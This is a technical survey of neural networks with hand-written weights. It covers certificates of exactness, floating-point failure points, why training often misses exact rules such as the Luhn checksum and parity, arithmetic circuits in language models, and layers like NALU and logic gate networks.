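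The rest of the proof shows by induction that after t rounds, every point's closeness is 4,096 minus the length of its shortest path with at most t edges, or 0 if that would be negative or there is no such path. This is true at the start, when only the source has a path. Suppose it is true after t rounds. A path with at most t + 1 edges either has at most t edges or consists of such a path to a neighbour and one more edge. The point's own closeness represents the shortest path of the first kind, and its largest message represents the shortest of the second kind. Each round keeps the larger of these two numbers, which represents the shorter path, so the claim is also true after t + 1 rounds.

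Neither the argument nor the arithmetic depends on how many points the graph has. M never exceeds 2 × 4,096 + 5 = 8,197, even at a point with a million neighbours, because taking a maximum involves no rounding. A network that added its neighbours' messages would need a limit on the number of neighbours.

The maze network has a similar certificate. A cell's update depends on whether the cell is a wall or the goal, and on the flags of the cell and its four neighbours. Of the 128 possible combinations, 80 can occur in practice, and the update is right in all of them. But the network also counts rounds, and its M can grow by 12 per round, so the theorem covers at most 1,398,101 rounds.

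### Twelve exact networks out of fifteen

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of their 15 written networks exact, including the day-of-week network after they corrected its one wrong constant. Each proof took about a minute or less of processor time.

| Network | Domain | What the certificate checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 327,680 inputs | Every input | 4.5 s |
| Day of the week | Dates from 1600 to 2399 | Every date | 8 s |
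| Roman numerals | 1 to 3,999 | Every numeral, with an error bound | 0.2 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | All games, however ties between moves fall | Every game, for losses | Under 2 s |
| Routing | 2³² addresses | 2²⁰ bit patterns | 23 s |
| Luhn checksum | 10¹⁶ strings | 145 states | 0.1 s |
| Sudoku validity | 9⁸¹ filled grids | Weights against a template | Under 1 s |
| Chess check | Boards with one white king, kings apart | A solver proof for each king square | 63 s |
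| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | Molecules with permitted bonds | Weights against a template | Under 1 s |
| Gene finder | DNA of every length | 192 transitions | Under 1 s |
| Maze distance | Grids of every size, up to 1,398,101 rounds | 80 local combinations | Under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | Graphs of every size, distances up to 4,096 | 16.8 million pairs, then induction | 2 s |

The tax network has only its $1.90 guarantee. The other two networks decode messages and detect motion from noisy signals, where even the best possible rule is sometimes wrong, so exactness in this sense doesn't apply to them.

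These proofs take little computation because of how the networks are built. Proving properties of ReLU networks is hard in general, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. When Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the tools were right on an average of 11% and wrong on 3%, and they reached no verdict on most of the rest. The largest network in that collection has about 170,000 parameters. The chess network has 194,618, but only 2,337 are nonzero, and those are all whole numbers.

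Some written networks act in an environment that involves chance, where there is no single correct output to check against. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) computed the probability that such a network meets a stated requirement. He used a model checker called Storm, which calculates this probability from a description of the environment instead of estimating it from simulated runs. All 18 networks in his experiments reached the highest probability that any policy could. This guarantee holds only if the description of the environment is accurate.

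### Predicting where a network fails

A proof that gives the exact limit within which a network is correct also predicts its first error. The shortest-path network can't represent a distance above 4,096. On a chain of edges of length 5, the 819th point is 4,095 from the source and the 820th is 4,100, so the first wrong answer should be at the 820th. With edges of length 1, it should be at the 4,097th. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded both predictions before running the network, and both were correct.

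They also predicted that the network would fail at the first edge in 16-bit formats, which many systems use to save memory and time. The float16 format has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it holds only even numbers. After one edge of length 5, the closeness should be 4,091, but it rounds to 4,092, which gives a distance of 4. In bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits, 4,091 rounds to 4,096, which gives a distance of 0. A builder who needs float16 can use a smaller starting closeness, up to 1,021, because the argument behind the float-safety theorem also works with 2¹¹ in place of 2²⁴.

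The tax network's point of failure is just as easy to find. The network measures income in hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the bias of −30 keeps the units for the other filing status switched off for an extra $3 million of income. For a single filer, the first of these units would otherwise switch on at $29,200, the standard deduction for joint filers. Errors should therefore start at $3,029,200, and they do. This is well above the certified limit of $2 million.

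For the maze network in 16-bit formats, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had only rough estimates. On a corridor of 40 cells, they expected the first float16 error between rounds 512 and 700, and it came at round 684. They traced the stored numbers only afterwards, and found that round 684 is the first where float16 can't represent one of them.

### What random tests miss

Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 200 copies of each of four certified networks and changed one parameter in each copy by setting it to zero, adding or subtracting 1, or reversing its sign. Using the certificates, they found that 567 of the copies were no longer exact. Random tests missed 42 of these, or 7.4%, and the misses were spread very unevenly over the four networks.

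| Network | Copies no longer exact | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 186 | 0 |
| Day of the week | 172 | 1 |
| Routing | 158 | 29 |
| Luhn checksum | 51 | 12 |

Random testing worked well for the arithmetic unit, which has only about 16 times as many possible inputs as the test used. In the routing network, a unit for a 20-bit prefix affects one address in a million, so 20,000 random addresses have about a 2% chance of including one that it affects.

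The Luhn network has a different weak spot. The units for the teeth at 120, 130 and 140 normally stay at zero unless the total reaches 120, which happens for about one random string in 165,000. These are nine of the 45 units that the network uses. Damage to them is invisible to almost any random test, although a tester who knew the design could easily write a string that reveals it. (Most of the 200 changes to this network were harmless, probably because its other 102 hidden units have no effect on the output.)

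### A stack that wears out

Recurrent networks that keep a stack of bits in one number are especially sensitive to rounding. Bates's library contains two versions. One uses four layers for each step of the simulated machine. It stores the stack in the base-4 encoding described earlier, which float32 can hold exactly for up to 12 bits. Bates claims only that this version is stable for typical inputs. A least-squares calculation sets some of its weights, so certifying the network would require checking that the stored values are exact.

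The other version needs only one layer per step but stores the stack in base 40. The fraction 1/40 has no exact binary form, so rounding can start with the first push. Removing a bit from the stack multiplies both the stored number and any error in it by 40. Valid stack values are all below 1, but with 64-bit numbers an initial error of 2⁻⁵³ grows to about 0.03 after nine removals and to more than 1 after ten. Bates estimates that nine removals are reliable and reports that the network degrades after about eight. That is enough to check whether a string of eight brackets is balanced.

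Higher precision only delays the failure, because each further removal uses up more than five bits. The transformer in the same library avoids the problem by storing only zeros and ones, and Bates describes it as numerically exact in float32.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate can't reveal an error in the specification itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a network for an outdated tax schedule would pass just as easily as one for the current schedule. The 2024 figures in their specification came from memory, but they later checked them against the tax authority's announcement and all matched. However, the specification is the rate schedule, but people with taxable incomes below $100,000 look up their tax in a separate table, so even an exact network could differ from the official amount for them.

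A network gives wrong answers without warning when its input is outside its domain. The day-of-week network returns a weekday for 30 February, and the chemistry network returns zero hydrogens for an atom with more bonds than it can have. The program that calls the network therefore has to check the input, or sometimes the output. For shortest paths, it should flag every answer of 4,096, because that answer is right only if the distance is exactly 4,096.

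The checking program can also contain mistakes. Murray proved his theory of rounding in a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof, but the program that applies it to networks is separate, unverified Python code. *TorchLean* (2026) narrows this kind of gap by defining float32 arithmetic at the level of individual bits inside the proof assistant Lean. It also proves that this arithmetic matches a simpler model that rounds real numbers, as long as no number overflows or becomes undefined. With such a definition, Lean could check a network's certificate and its arithmetic together.

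Finally, the hardware may not use the arithmetic that the proof assumes. Recent Nvidia graphics processors can speed up float32 calculations with a mode called TF32, which drops all but the first 10 binary digits after the leading one in each input. According to PyTorch, this mode is off by default for matrix multiplication but on for convolutions, the operation in which a network applies the same weights at every place in a grid or sequence. The maze, chess and gene networks all use convolutions, so on such a processor the default settings violate the theorem's assumptions. Whole numbers up to 2,048 survive the shortening, which may be enough for the chess network's small weights. The maze network's counters grow past that, and it might fail at about the same point as in float16. PyTorch restores full precision for convolutions with one line:

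```
torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision = "ieee"
```

That line does not rule out fast convolution methods, such as Winograd's, which replace the original sums with different intermediate values. The theorem does not cover those values, so the builder has to make sure the software computes each convolution as a plain sum of products.

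## Why training on examples often stops short of the exact rule

Even when an architecture can hold a rule exactly, gradient descent may not find the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the gap by training networks with the same architectures as ten of their written ones. For most tasks they tried twelve settings, combining three learning rates, two widths (the written network's and four times that), and training with or without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. They chose the setting that did best on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, trained it from three random starts and tested the results. These are some of the scores:

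| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 10.2 million numbers | New numbers | 49–51% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Day of the week | Dates from 1900 to 2099 | Other dates from 1600 to 2399 | 7–15% (guessing gives 14%) |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 3,999 | 0% |
| Roman numerals | A random half of 1 to 3,999 | The other half | 96–97% |
| 8-bit addition | 1% of the arithmetic unit's inputs | Unseen additions | 42–54% |
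| Maze distance | 10 × 10 grids | New 10 × 10 grids | 98.6–99.7% of cells |
| Maze distance | 10 × 10 grids | 30 × 30 grids | 0.005–0.15% of cells |
| Chess check | 20,000 positions | 20,000 other positions | 89% |
| Sudoku validity | New grids at every step | Valid grids and five kinds of invalid ones | 100% |

The hand-written networks score 100% on all these tests, but the comparison is uneven because their writer had the specification, while the trained networks were fitted only to examples. The results show what examples can leave out when a specification exists. They don't show that writing weights by hand could replace training when there is no specification.

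Training can fall short of the exact rule because it stops too early or uses too few examples. On Sudoku, the best setting had reached only about 60% after 8,000 training steps, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had earlier claimed that gradient descent could not find the rule. They withdrew the claim after every network trained for 30,000 steps answered all 12,000 test grids correctly, including networks as wide as the hand-written one. In another task, networks trained on 3,000 internet addresses routed about 98% of new ones correctly, while earlier networks trained on ten to a hundred times as many reached 100%.

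### Inputs that never occur in training

More examples of the same kind would not close some of the gaps. The day-of-week network has a separate input for each of eight centuries. Its training dates run from 1900 to 2099 and use only two of those inputs, so the other six are 0 on every training example.

Gradient descent changes the weight from an input x in proportion to δx, where δ measures how the error responds to the unit's total. If x is always 0 during training, the weight keeps its random starting value, or shrinks by a fixed factor at each step under weight decay. In a check with 2,000 training steps, the weights from the six unused inputs did not change, while others changed by up to 0.18. A date in 1750 uses inputs that were always 0 in training, so the network adds leftover random numbers to its calculation.

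Bhattacharjee and colleagues also entered the century as a single number, which does vary in training, but the network still scored only 0.6–2.9% on other centuries, well below guessing. Changing the encoding this way didn't fix the problem because dates from two centuries don't determine what happens in the rest.

When a rule takes a numerical input, training examples may not determine its behavior outside the training range. Suppose two rules agree up to some point K beyond that range, after which their slopes differ by r. Both rules produce the same training examples, so a learner cannot tell them apart. At any x beyond K, the correct answers differ by r(x − K), so the learner's answer must be off by at least half that amount for at least one of the rules.

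Income tax is an example. In the 2024 schedule, a single filer's rate rises from 35% to 37% at an income of about $624,000. A schedule that stayed at 35% would produce the same training data for incomes up to $500,000. At $1 million above the threshold, the two taxes differ by $20,000, so any learner trained on that data is off by at least $10,000 for one of the two schedules. The theorem doesn't determine which one. Nine networks trained on this income range all gave too little tax above it, with an average error of about $30,800, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues had not tuned the training.

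### Checksums that give the gradient no direction

The Luhn failure needs another explanation, because the training numbers include every digit in every position. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem concerns a family of checksums that, at each position, either apply Luhn's doubling table to the digit or leave it unchanged. For sixteen digits there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such checksums, and Luhn is the one that doubles every other digit. The architecture can compute any of them, since only the input weights need to change.

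For every scheme in the family, knowing any fifteen digits of a random number doesn't help predict whether it is valid. The ten possible digits give ten different remainders, whether they go through the doubling table or stay unchanged. So whatever the other fifteen digits are, exactly one value of the missing digit makes the number valid, and the chance is one in ten, the same as when no digits are known. A network can't start with a rough rule that uses a few digits and refine it, because no such rule does better than guessing.

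Different schemes also give almost uncorrelated answers. The correlation is 0.11 if two schemes differ at one position, and less than 0.0002 if they differ at five positions and agree at one or more others.

This leaves the gradient with very little information about the target. For squared error, the gradient is the sum of a part that is the same for every scheme and a part that measures how the scheme's answers correlate with the network's sensitivity to each weight. That sensitivity doesn't depend on which scheme supplied the answers, and a single function can't correlate strongly with many sets of answers that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. The gradient is therefore almost the same for every scheme in a large, suitably chosen part of the family, and the differences shrink exponentially as the numbers get longer. In a numerical check with 64 schemes and 200,000 strings, the differences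 were no larger than the sampling noise.

This limit applies to learning by gradients, since the examples contain enough information to identify the rule. A program that tried all 65,536 schemes could usually find the right one from about ten valid numbers, because each number has at most about a one-in-five chance of passing a wrong scheme.

The theorem describes how well the gradient separates many schemes on average, for uniformly random digits, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained on one fixed scheme with a balanced mix of valid and invalid numbers. They made one fifth of the invalid numbers by swapping neighbouring digits, which leaves a faint pattern in pairs of digits. When they repeated the training with uniformly random digits, the networks still did no better than guessing. Both results are consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't imply either.

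Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe five kinds of failure, but their two theorems cover only two of them. In the Roman numeral task, the training examples include the letter M, inside CM for 900, but no numeral that begins with M, so the failure above 999 is not a case of unused inputs. In the maze task, the wider network learns an update that is nearly right on small grids, but it must apply that update many more times on larger grids, and the errors build up. A network trained at the same width as the hand-written one fails even on 10 × 10 grids, getting only 25–52% of cells right. No theorem explains these failures, or the shortfalls on tasks such as chess and 8-bit addition, which may need more data or a better training recipe.

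### Parity and the preference for few layers

Shaw and colleagues developed a way to find what a training set leaves undetermined. They start with a program that computes the rule and remove every if-then rule, and every condition within a rule, that makes no difference on the training set. If the remaining "minimal" program still works on the test set, the training examples cover everything the program needs. If it fails, some weights in the compiled network can change freely without affecting any training answer.

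They applied this to three programs for parity, with training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40. Two of the programs pass a running result along the string, one position per layer. The one that uses absolute positions fails on longer strings once it is minimal, because nothing in training requires a rule for position 21. The one that uses only relative positions, with the seven rules described earlier, still works at every length. The third program, Sum + Modulo, uses one attention head to count the 1s and a feedforward layer to look up whether the count is odd. It needs only one layer but 31 rules. Its minimal version handles longer strings only if they contain no more 1s than the training strings did, because its lookup table has no entries for larger counts.

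Shaw and colleagues then trained networks on each program's intermediate values, which they call trace supervision. These networks succeeded and failed on the same cases as the minimal programs. With ordinary training on inputs and answers, every variant they tried behaved like Sum + Modulo, handling some longer strings but not strings with more 1s than it had seen. Networks that reuse the same weights in every layer could have learned the seven-rule program, which generalises up to the number of layers available, but they didn't. Training evidently did not favour the program with the fewest rules, since the networks resembled the one that takes the fewest layers to run.

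Missing data can't fully explain why training stops short of the exact rule. On SCAN, a benchmark that maps commands to actions, the minimal version of Shaw and colleagues' program scores 100% on the hardest test sets, so the training examples cover every rule it needs. The program runs for up to 512 layers, but Transformers trained on the same examples did poorly on those tests even with 256 layers to process the command and 256 to generate the actions.

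### Breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford

Saldyt and Kambhampati studied the same preference in graph attention networks by comparing Bellman–Ford with two ways of exploring a graph, breadth-first search and depth-first search. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before turning back to try another.

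They judged learned networks on effectiveness, meaning accuracy on the task, and faithfulness, meaning how closely the network's inner workings resemble the algorithm's. To measure faithfulness, they checked whether the network could predict the algorithm's intermediate steps and whether its attention picked out the same points as the attention in their written version.

The training graphs had at most 16 points, and the test graphs were larger. The networks normally also learned from traces, records of the algorithm's intermediate steps. Average accuracy was as follows:

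| Training | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman–Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| With standard traces | 94.8% | 11.8% | 86.6% |
| With traces made more alike | 92.9% | 11.7% | Not tested |
| Without traces | 98.7% | 16.5% | 90.1% |

On depth-first search, the networks reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training, so they had learned something that worked only at those sizes. The middle row shows a test of whether the longer, more complicated depth-first traces were the cause. Saldyt and Kambhampati lengthened the breadth-first traces by recording one neighbour at a time and reduced the depth-first traces to the essentials, but the gap between the two searches hardly changed.

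Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship overall between a network's accuracy and its faithfulness to the algorithm. Even for breadth-first search, the networks predicted the intermediate steps well only at the beginning, and their attention soon stopped resembling the algorithm's. A score close to 100% is therefore weak evidence that a trained network follows the textbook algorithm.

They also trained very small networks of about 500 parameters, a size at which they had written exact weights for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford. Over 1,024 random starts, the best Bellman–Ford network scored 59%, or 89% with the added layers that make the algorithm easier to write. When they started training from the exact weights, average accuracy fell to just over 80%, with large differences between runs. So gradient descent can move away from an exact solution as well as fail to find one.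 Keeping the written weights fixed while training the rest of a larger system prevents this.

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose, as a preliminary hypothesis, that training works best for algorithms in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in very few steps. Breadth-first search is in NC, while computer scientists conjecture that depth-first search is inherently sequential. Saldyt and Kambhampati also suggest that other causes contribute. For example, an exact algorithm often needs a precise value in a single number, while trained networks tend to spread information over many numbers.

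The Luhn checksum is evidence against any strong version of this idea. The hand-written network computes it with one hidden layer, so the rule is highly parallel, yet training fails to learn it. Parity is also in NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel, even if a particular program computes it one step at a time. Shaw and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that training favours programs with few sequential steps, though it may still fail to find them.

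### Modular addition, written and learned

For addition modulo p, where the result starts again from 0 on reaching p, formulas and training produce much the same network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for the weights of a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. The numbers n and m enter as one-hot codes, and there is one output for each possible answer q. A hidden unit with frequency k has these weights:

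from n: cos(2πkn/p + α)

from m: cos(2πkm/p + β)

to q: cos(2πkq/p + α + β)

The shifts α and β are random and differ from unit to unit. Squaring the sum of the first two cosines produces, among other terms, their product, which contains a wave that depends on n + m. Multiplying that wave by the output weight gives

½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

plus terms that still contain α or β. The shifts have cancelled in this one term. When q is the right answer, the cosine equals 1 at every frequency, so all the units add up. For any other q, the waves mostly cancel. With p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, the sum of the cosines for frequencies 1 and 2 is 2 for the right answer, 2, and −½ for each of the others.

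The terms that still contain random shifts cancel only approximately, so the outputs are approximate, but the network picks the right answer once it has enough units. A builder can also choose the shifts so that the unwanted terms cancel exactly. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and others that, with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units (384 for p = 97), the network with the widest margin between right and wrong answers uses every frequency and consists entirely of cosine units whose shifts follow this rule.

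Gromov also trained networks on about half of the 9,409 pairs for p = 97. The networks first memorised the training pairs but failed on the rest. Much later, their accuracy on the rest rose abruptly, an effect called grokking. The learned weights were waves with the same frequencies, and in most units the output shift was close to the sum of the two input shifts. The trained networks reached perfect test accuracy with fewer units than the formula, because the optimiser adjusts the shifts to cancel better than random ones do. They also contained some noise that is absent from the formula.

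*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) found similar agreement for sums of four numbers modulo 11. In both studies, the training set contained about half of all possible inputs. The Luhn checksum is also a sum followed by a remainder, but it adds sixteen digits, so 10.2 million examples cover only about a billionth of the possible inputs. This lower coverage probably explains much of the difference in results.

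*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the learned solutions in terms of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. Each unit is positive on a roughly evenly spaced set of numbers, and combining several of these sets leaves one answer. The number of sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a trained network can use far fewer frequencies than the formula does.

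Neither method works for every rule. Gromov's networks could learn multiplication modulo p, for which he had no formula. When p is prime, a builder could treat zero separately and multiply the other remainders by adding exponents, since they are all powers of the same number. For n³ + nm² + m modulo 97, which a lookup table would hold exactly, test accuracy never rose above 1%, even with 90% of the pairs in training.

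### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning from text. What they learn looks less like a single algorithm than what *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) called a "bag of heuristics", a small set of units that each respond to a simple pattern. One may be active when the result lies in a certain range, another when it leaves a particular remainder after division by some number, and another when its digits fit a template. One unit in the study promotes answers such as 5, 05 and 005. The units' combined effects determine the result, and the right answer usually gets the most support.

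Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku found a related split in how the model adds numbers. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), one pathway estimates the rough size of the result and another finds its last digit. For 38 + 47, an estimate in the eighties and a last digit of 5 leave 85 as the only possible answer. If the estimate could be off by ten or more, the two together would not determine the answer.

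Language models seem to use some of the same units for a calculation when it is presented in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. They identified the units that mattered most in each format and found a small set shared across formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared units' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The successful run had used the same numbers, so the copied activations may already have contained the answer. The experiment shows where the model assembles its answer, but it doesn't show that the model's method is reliable.

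Other studies find more structure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark find that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which encodes both a number's overall size and its position on several circles. They propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, much as the networks for modular addition do. *Modular Arithmetic* identifies separate groups of units for different digit positions and argues that they form a structured process. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even to reason about cyclic concepts such as months.

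*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B is a general algorithm, even though each of its parts is ambiguous. On a circle with period 5, the sum 8 + 6 = 14 has the same position as 4, 9 or 19, so the circuit needs a circle with period 20 to tell them apart. On this account, overlapping partial answers don't show that the method is a mere collection of tricks. The written comb for the Luhn rule also combines many units that are uninformative alone, but unlike the language model's circuit, it has been proved correct for every total.

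A method that works reliably for short sums must also work when a model repeats it over many digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short program and still made some errors.

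In most of the errors, the model either shifted one number by a few places or made a carrying mistake, carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. Together these made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shifts came partly from how digits are grouped in the model's input. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three.

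The carrying errors appeared to be independent of one another. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19 columns in a random 100-digit sum are borderline, so a model with a 1% error rate on each would have an 83% chance of making no carrying errors. Any nonzero error rate makes failure more likely as sums get longer, which is why the hand-written adders need an exact step to handle sums of every length.

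*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) compares training weights with writing them directly in the same small language model, Qwen2.5. Added weights trained on practice sums became less accurate as the numbers grew. An AI agent with the same practice material wrote an addition module directly into the model, and in all ten sessions the result was correct on every test problem, including lengths the agent had not been able to try. However, the module works out carries over a window of columns, so the test, like AdderBoard's random pairs, is a weak check on long carries.

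## Layers designed so that trained weights can be read as a formula

A builder who has examples but no procedure can't write the weights directly. They can instead train a network whose layers allow only a limited set of operations, so that the final weights can be read as a rule. Training still produces approximate numbers, so a last step replaces them with whole numbers, named functions, logic gates or lines of code. Whether the result is exact depends on that step.

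### From 0.98 to 1

Suppose a unit with two inputs and no bias learns the weights 0.98 and 1.03 from examples of addition. It computes 0.98a + 1.03b, so its error is 0.03b − 0.02a, which grows in proportion to the inputs:

| a | b | Output | Correct sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,100 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,309.8 | 10,010 | 299.8 |

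On whole numbers from 0 to 10, the error never exceeds 0.3, so rounding the output to the nearest whole number would give 100% accuracy in a test on that range. The first failure comes at 0 + 17, where the output is 17.51. Setting both weights to 1 removes the error for every pair of numbers, and in float32 the sums of non-negative whole numbers stay exact up to 2²⁴.

Rounding the weights to 1 assumes that the rule has whole-number coefficients. If a shop takes 2% off one item and adds 3% to another, 0.98 and 1.03 are the right weights for the total price, and changing them to 1 introduces errors. Data can often show whether to round. On noise-free examples, rounding lowers the error to zero if the rule is a plain sum, but raises it from zero for the shop's prices. The two formulas differ by at most 0.3 for inputs up to 10, however, so a small, noisy sample from that range may not distinguish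 them. The builder then needs examples with larger inputs or a specification of the rule.

### Units that add and multiply

Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, designed a layer, the NALU, whose weights tend towards −1, 0 and 1. Training adjusts two numbers u and v for each weight, and the weight itself is

w = tanh(u) / (1 + e^(−v))

This formula flattens out near −1, 0 and 1, so weights tend to settle there. When u and v are both 3, the weight is about 0.948. No finite u and v give exactly 1, so a builder who wants an exact sum still has to round the weight.

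One part of the layer adds its weighted inputs. Another multiplies by adding logarithms:

exp(w₁ log(|a| + ε) + w₂ log(|b| + ε))

The small constant ε prevents the layer from taking the logarithm of zero. Ignoring ε, weights of 1 and 1 give ab for positive inputs, and weights of 1 and −1 give a/b. The absolute value discards signs, so −3 times 4 comes out as 12. A gate, which is a learned number between 0 and 1, mixes the two parts.

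Trask and colleagues scored errors on a scale where 100 is the error of an untrained network. Outside the training range, the best ordinary feedforward network scored 42.6 on addition and 10.1 on multiplication, while the NALU scored 0.0 on both. Small errors still grew with repetition. When a network had to add up the digits in a series of pictures, the average error of the adding part alone rose from 1.4 for ten pictures to 57 for a thousand.

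The NALU was also hard to train. In *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen (2020) trained each of several kinds of unit from 100 random starts. They counted a run as successful if its error outside the training range was lower than that of a network whose weights were off by 0.00001.

| Unit | Multiplication | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| The NALU's parts, used separately | 31% | 100% | 100% |
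| Madsen and Johansen's units | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Madsen and Johansen traced much of the trouble to the gate, which settled on addition or multiplication almost at random, and left it out of their design. Their addition unit trains each weight w directly, clips it to the range from −1 to 1, and adds a penalty equal to the smaller of |w| and 1 − |w|. The penalty is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. It pushes a weight of 0.98 up towards 1, but it pushes a weight of 0.4 down towards 0 even if the right value is 1. They therefore switch the penalty on only after the weights have had time to get close to their right values.

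Their multiplication unit keeps each weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies together one factor for each input x:

wx + 1 − w

A weight of 1 turns the factor into x, and a weight of 0 turns it into 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The unit can handle negative inputs because it doesn't use logarithms. Madsen and Johansen left out division because 1/x grows without bound near zero, and they found that allowing division also made multiplication harder to learn. On some input ranges, such as 1.1 to 1.2, none of the units they tried learned to multiply.

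### When rounding changes the rule

A weight far from a whole number may be correct. *Neural Power Units* (2020) brought back division and powers by using complex numbers, which keep track of the sign. The weights in such a unit are exponents. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025) points out that a square root needs a weight of 0.5. Rounding that weight to 0 would make the output 1, and rounding it to 1 would return the input unchanged.

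Layers can also compensate for one another. Suppose two hidden units each compute 0.8a + 0.8b, and the output unit gives each of them the weight 0.625. The output is exactly a + b, since 2 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 1, but rounding every weight to the nearest whole number changes it to 2a + 2b. Madsen and Johansen's results suggest this is a practical danger. The NALU's adding part succeeded on addition from all 100 starts, yet its weight furthest from a whole number was off by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.00003 for their own addition unit.

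Madsen and Johansen also trained a multiplication unit together with a network that read handwritten digits. For a picture of a 9, the reading network could output 81 while the multiplication unit used a weight of 0.1, and the answer would still be right because 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. But rounding the weight to 0 would have removed the digit from the product, so they added a further penalty to prevent such solutions.

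Rounding the trained weights produces a new network, which the builder has to test or certify separately. Rounding is safest when the specification requires whole-number coefficients, every weight is already very close to a whole number, and the rounded network does at least as well as the original on large inputs not used in training.

### Curves replaced by named functions

Arithmetic units can't express a rule that contains a sine or an exponential. Equation-learner networks replace ReLU in their hidden units with named functions, such as sine, cosine and multiplication. A penalty shrinks the weights during training, and the builder deletes those that end up near zero. The remaining connections form an equation whose coefficients may still need rounding.

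In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own adjustable curve instead of a weight, and each unit adds up the results. The builder therefore doesn't have to choose the functions in advance. After training, a program compares each curve with a library of functions and replaces it with the best match, stretched and shifted to fit.

Choosing the wrong symbolic function can cause a far larger error than rounding a coefficient. Between 0 and 0.5, the functions x² and 2 − 2 cos x differ by at most about 0.005, so a slightly inaccurate curve could match either. At x = 10, however, x² is 100 and 2 − 2 cos x is about 3.7.

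The standard procedure fits a symbol to each curve in isolation. According to *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), this makes the choice of symbol sensitive to the random start and ignores how the replacements affect one another. The paper instead evaluates each candidate symbol inside the complete network. One version of this method lowered the median squared error on test data by up to 99.8%, though a low test error does not establish that the program found the right formula.

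### Gates and thresholds

Rules about true and false values need different units. In a differentiable logic gate network, each unit takes two inputs and must become one of the 16 Boolean functions of two bits, such as AND or OR. A choice between gates has no gradient, so during training the unit computes a weighted average of all 16. Each gate has a version for numbers between 0 and 1, such as ab for AND and a + b − ab for OR. If a unit gives AND a weight of 0.9 and OR a weight of 0.1, the inputs 1 and 0 produce 0.1. After training, the builder keeps only the gate with the largest weight, and the same inputs produce 0.

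Switching to single gates used to reduce accuracy. In *Mind the Gap: Removing the Discretization Gap in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) cut this drop in accuracy by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster by adding random noise to the choice of gates during training. In *LILogic Net* (2025), the switch changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points by the end of training. But two networks with the same accuracy can still disagree on particular inputs, so these figures don't show that the circuit computes the same function as the network it came from.

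Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved that replacing each unit's weighted mix of gates with its likeliest gate can cause errors even when every unit strongly favours one gate. Take 1,000 units whose outputs the network adds up, and suppose the right total is always 10. Each unit gives a weight of 0.99 to the gate that always returns 0 and 0.01 to the gate that always returns 1, so the total is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is correct. Keeping only the likeliest gate in each unit gives 0. A circuit with ten constant 1s would be correct, but no unit's own weights show whether it should be one of the ten. With 100,000 units, the weight on the favoured gate rises to 0.9999 and the error is still 10.

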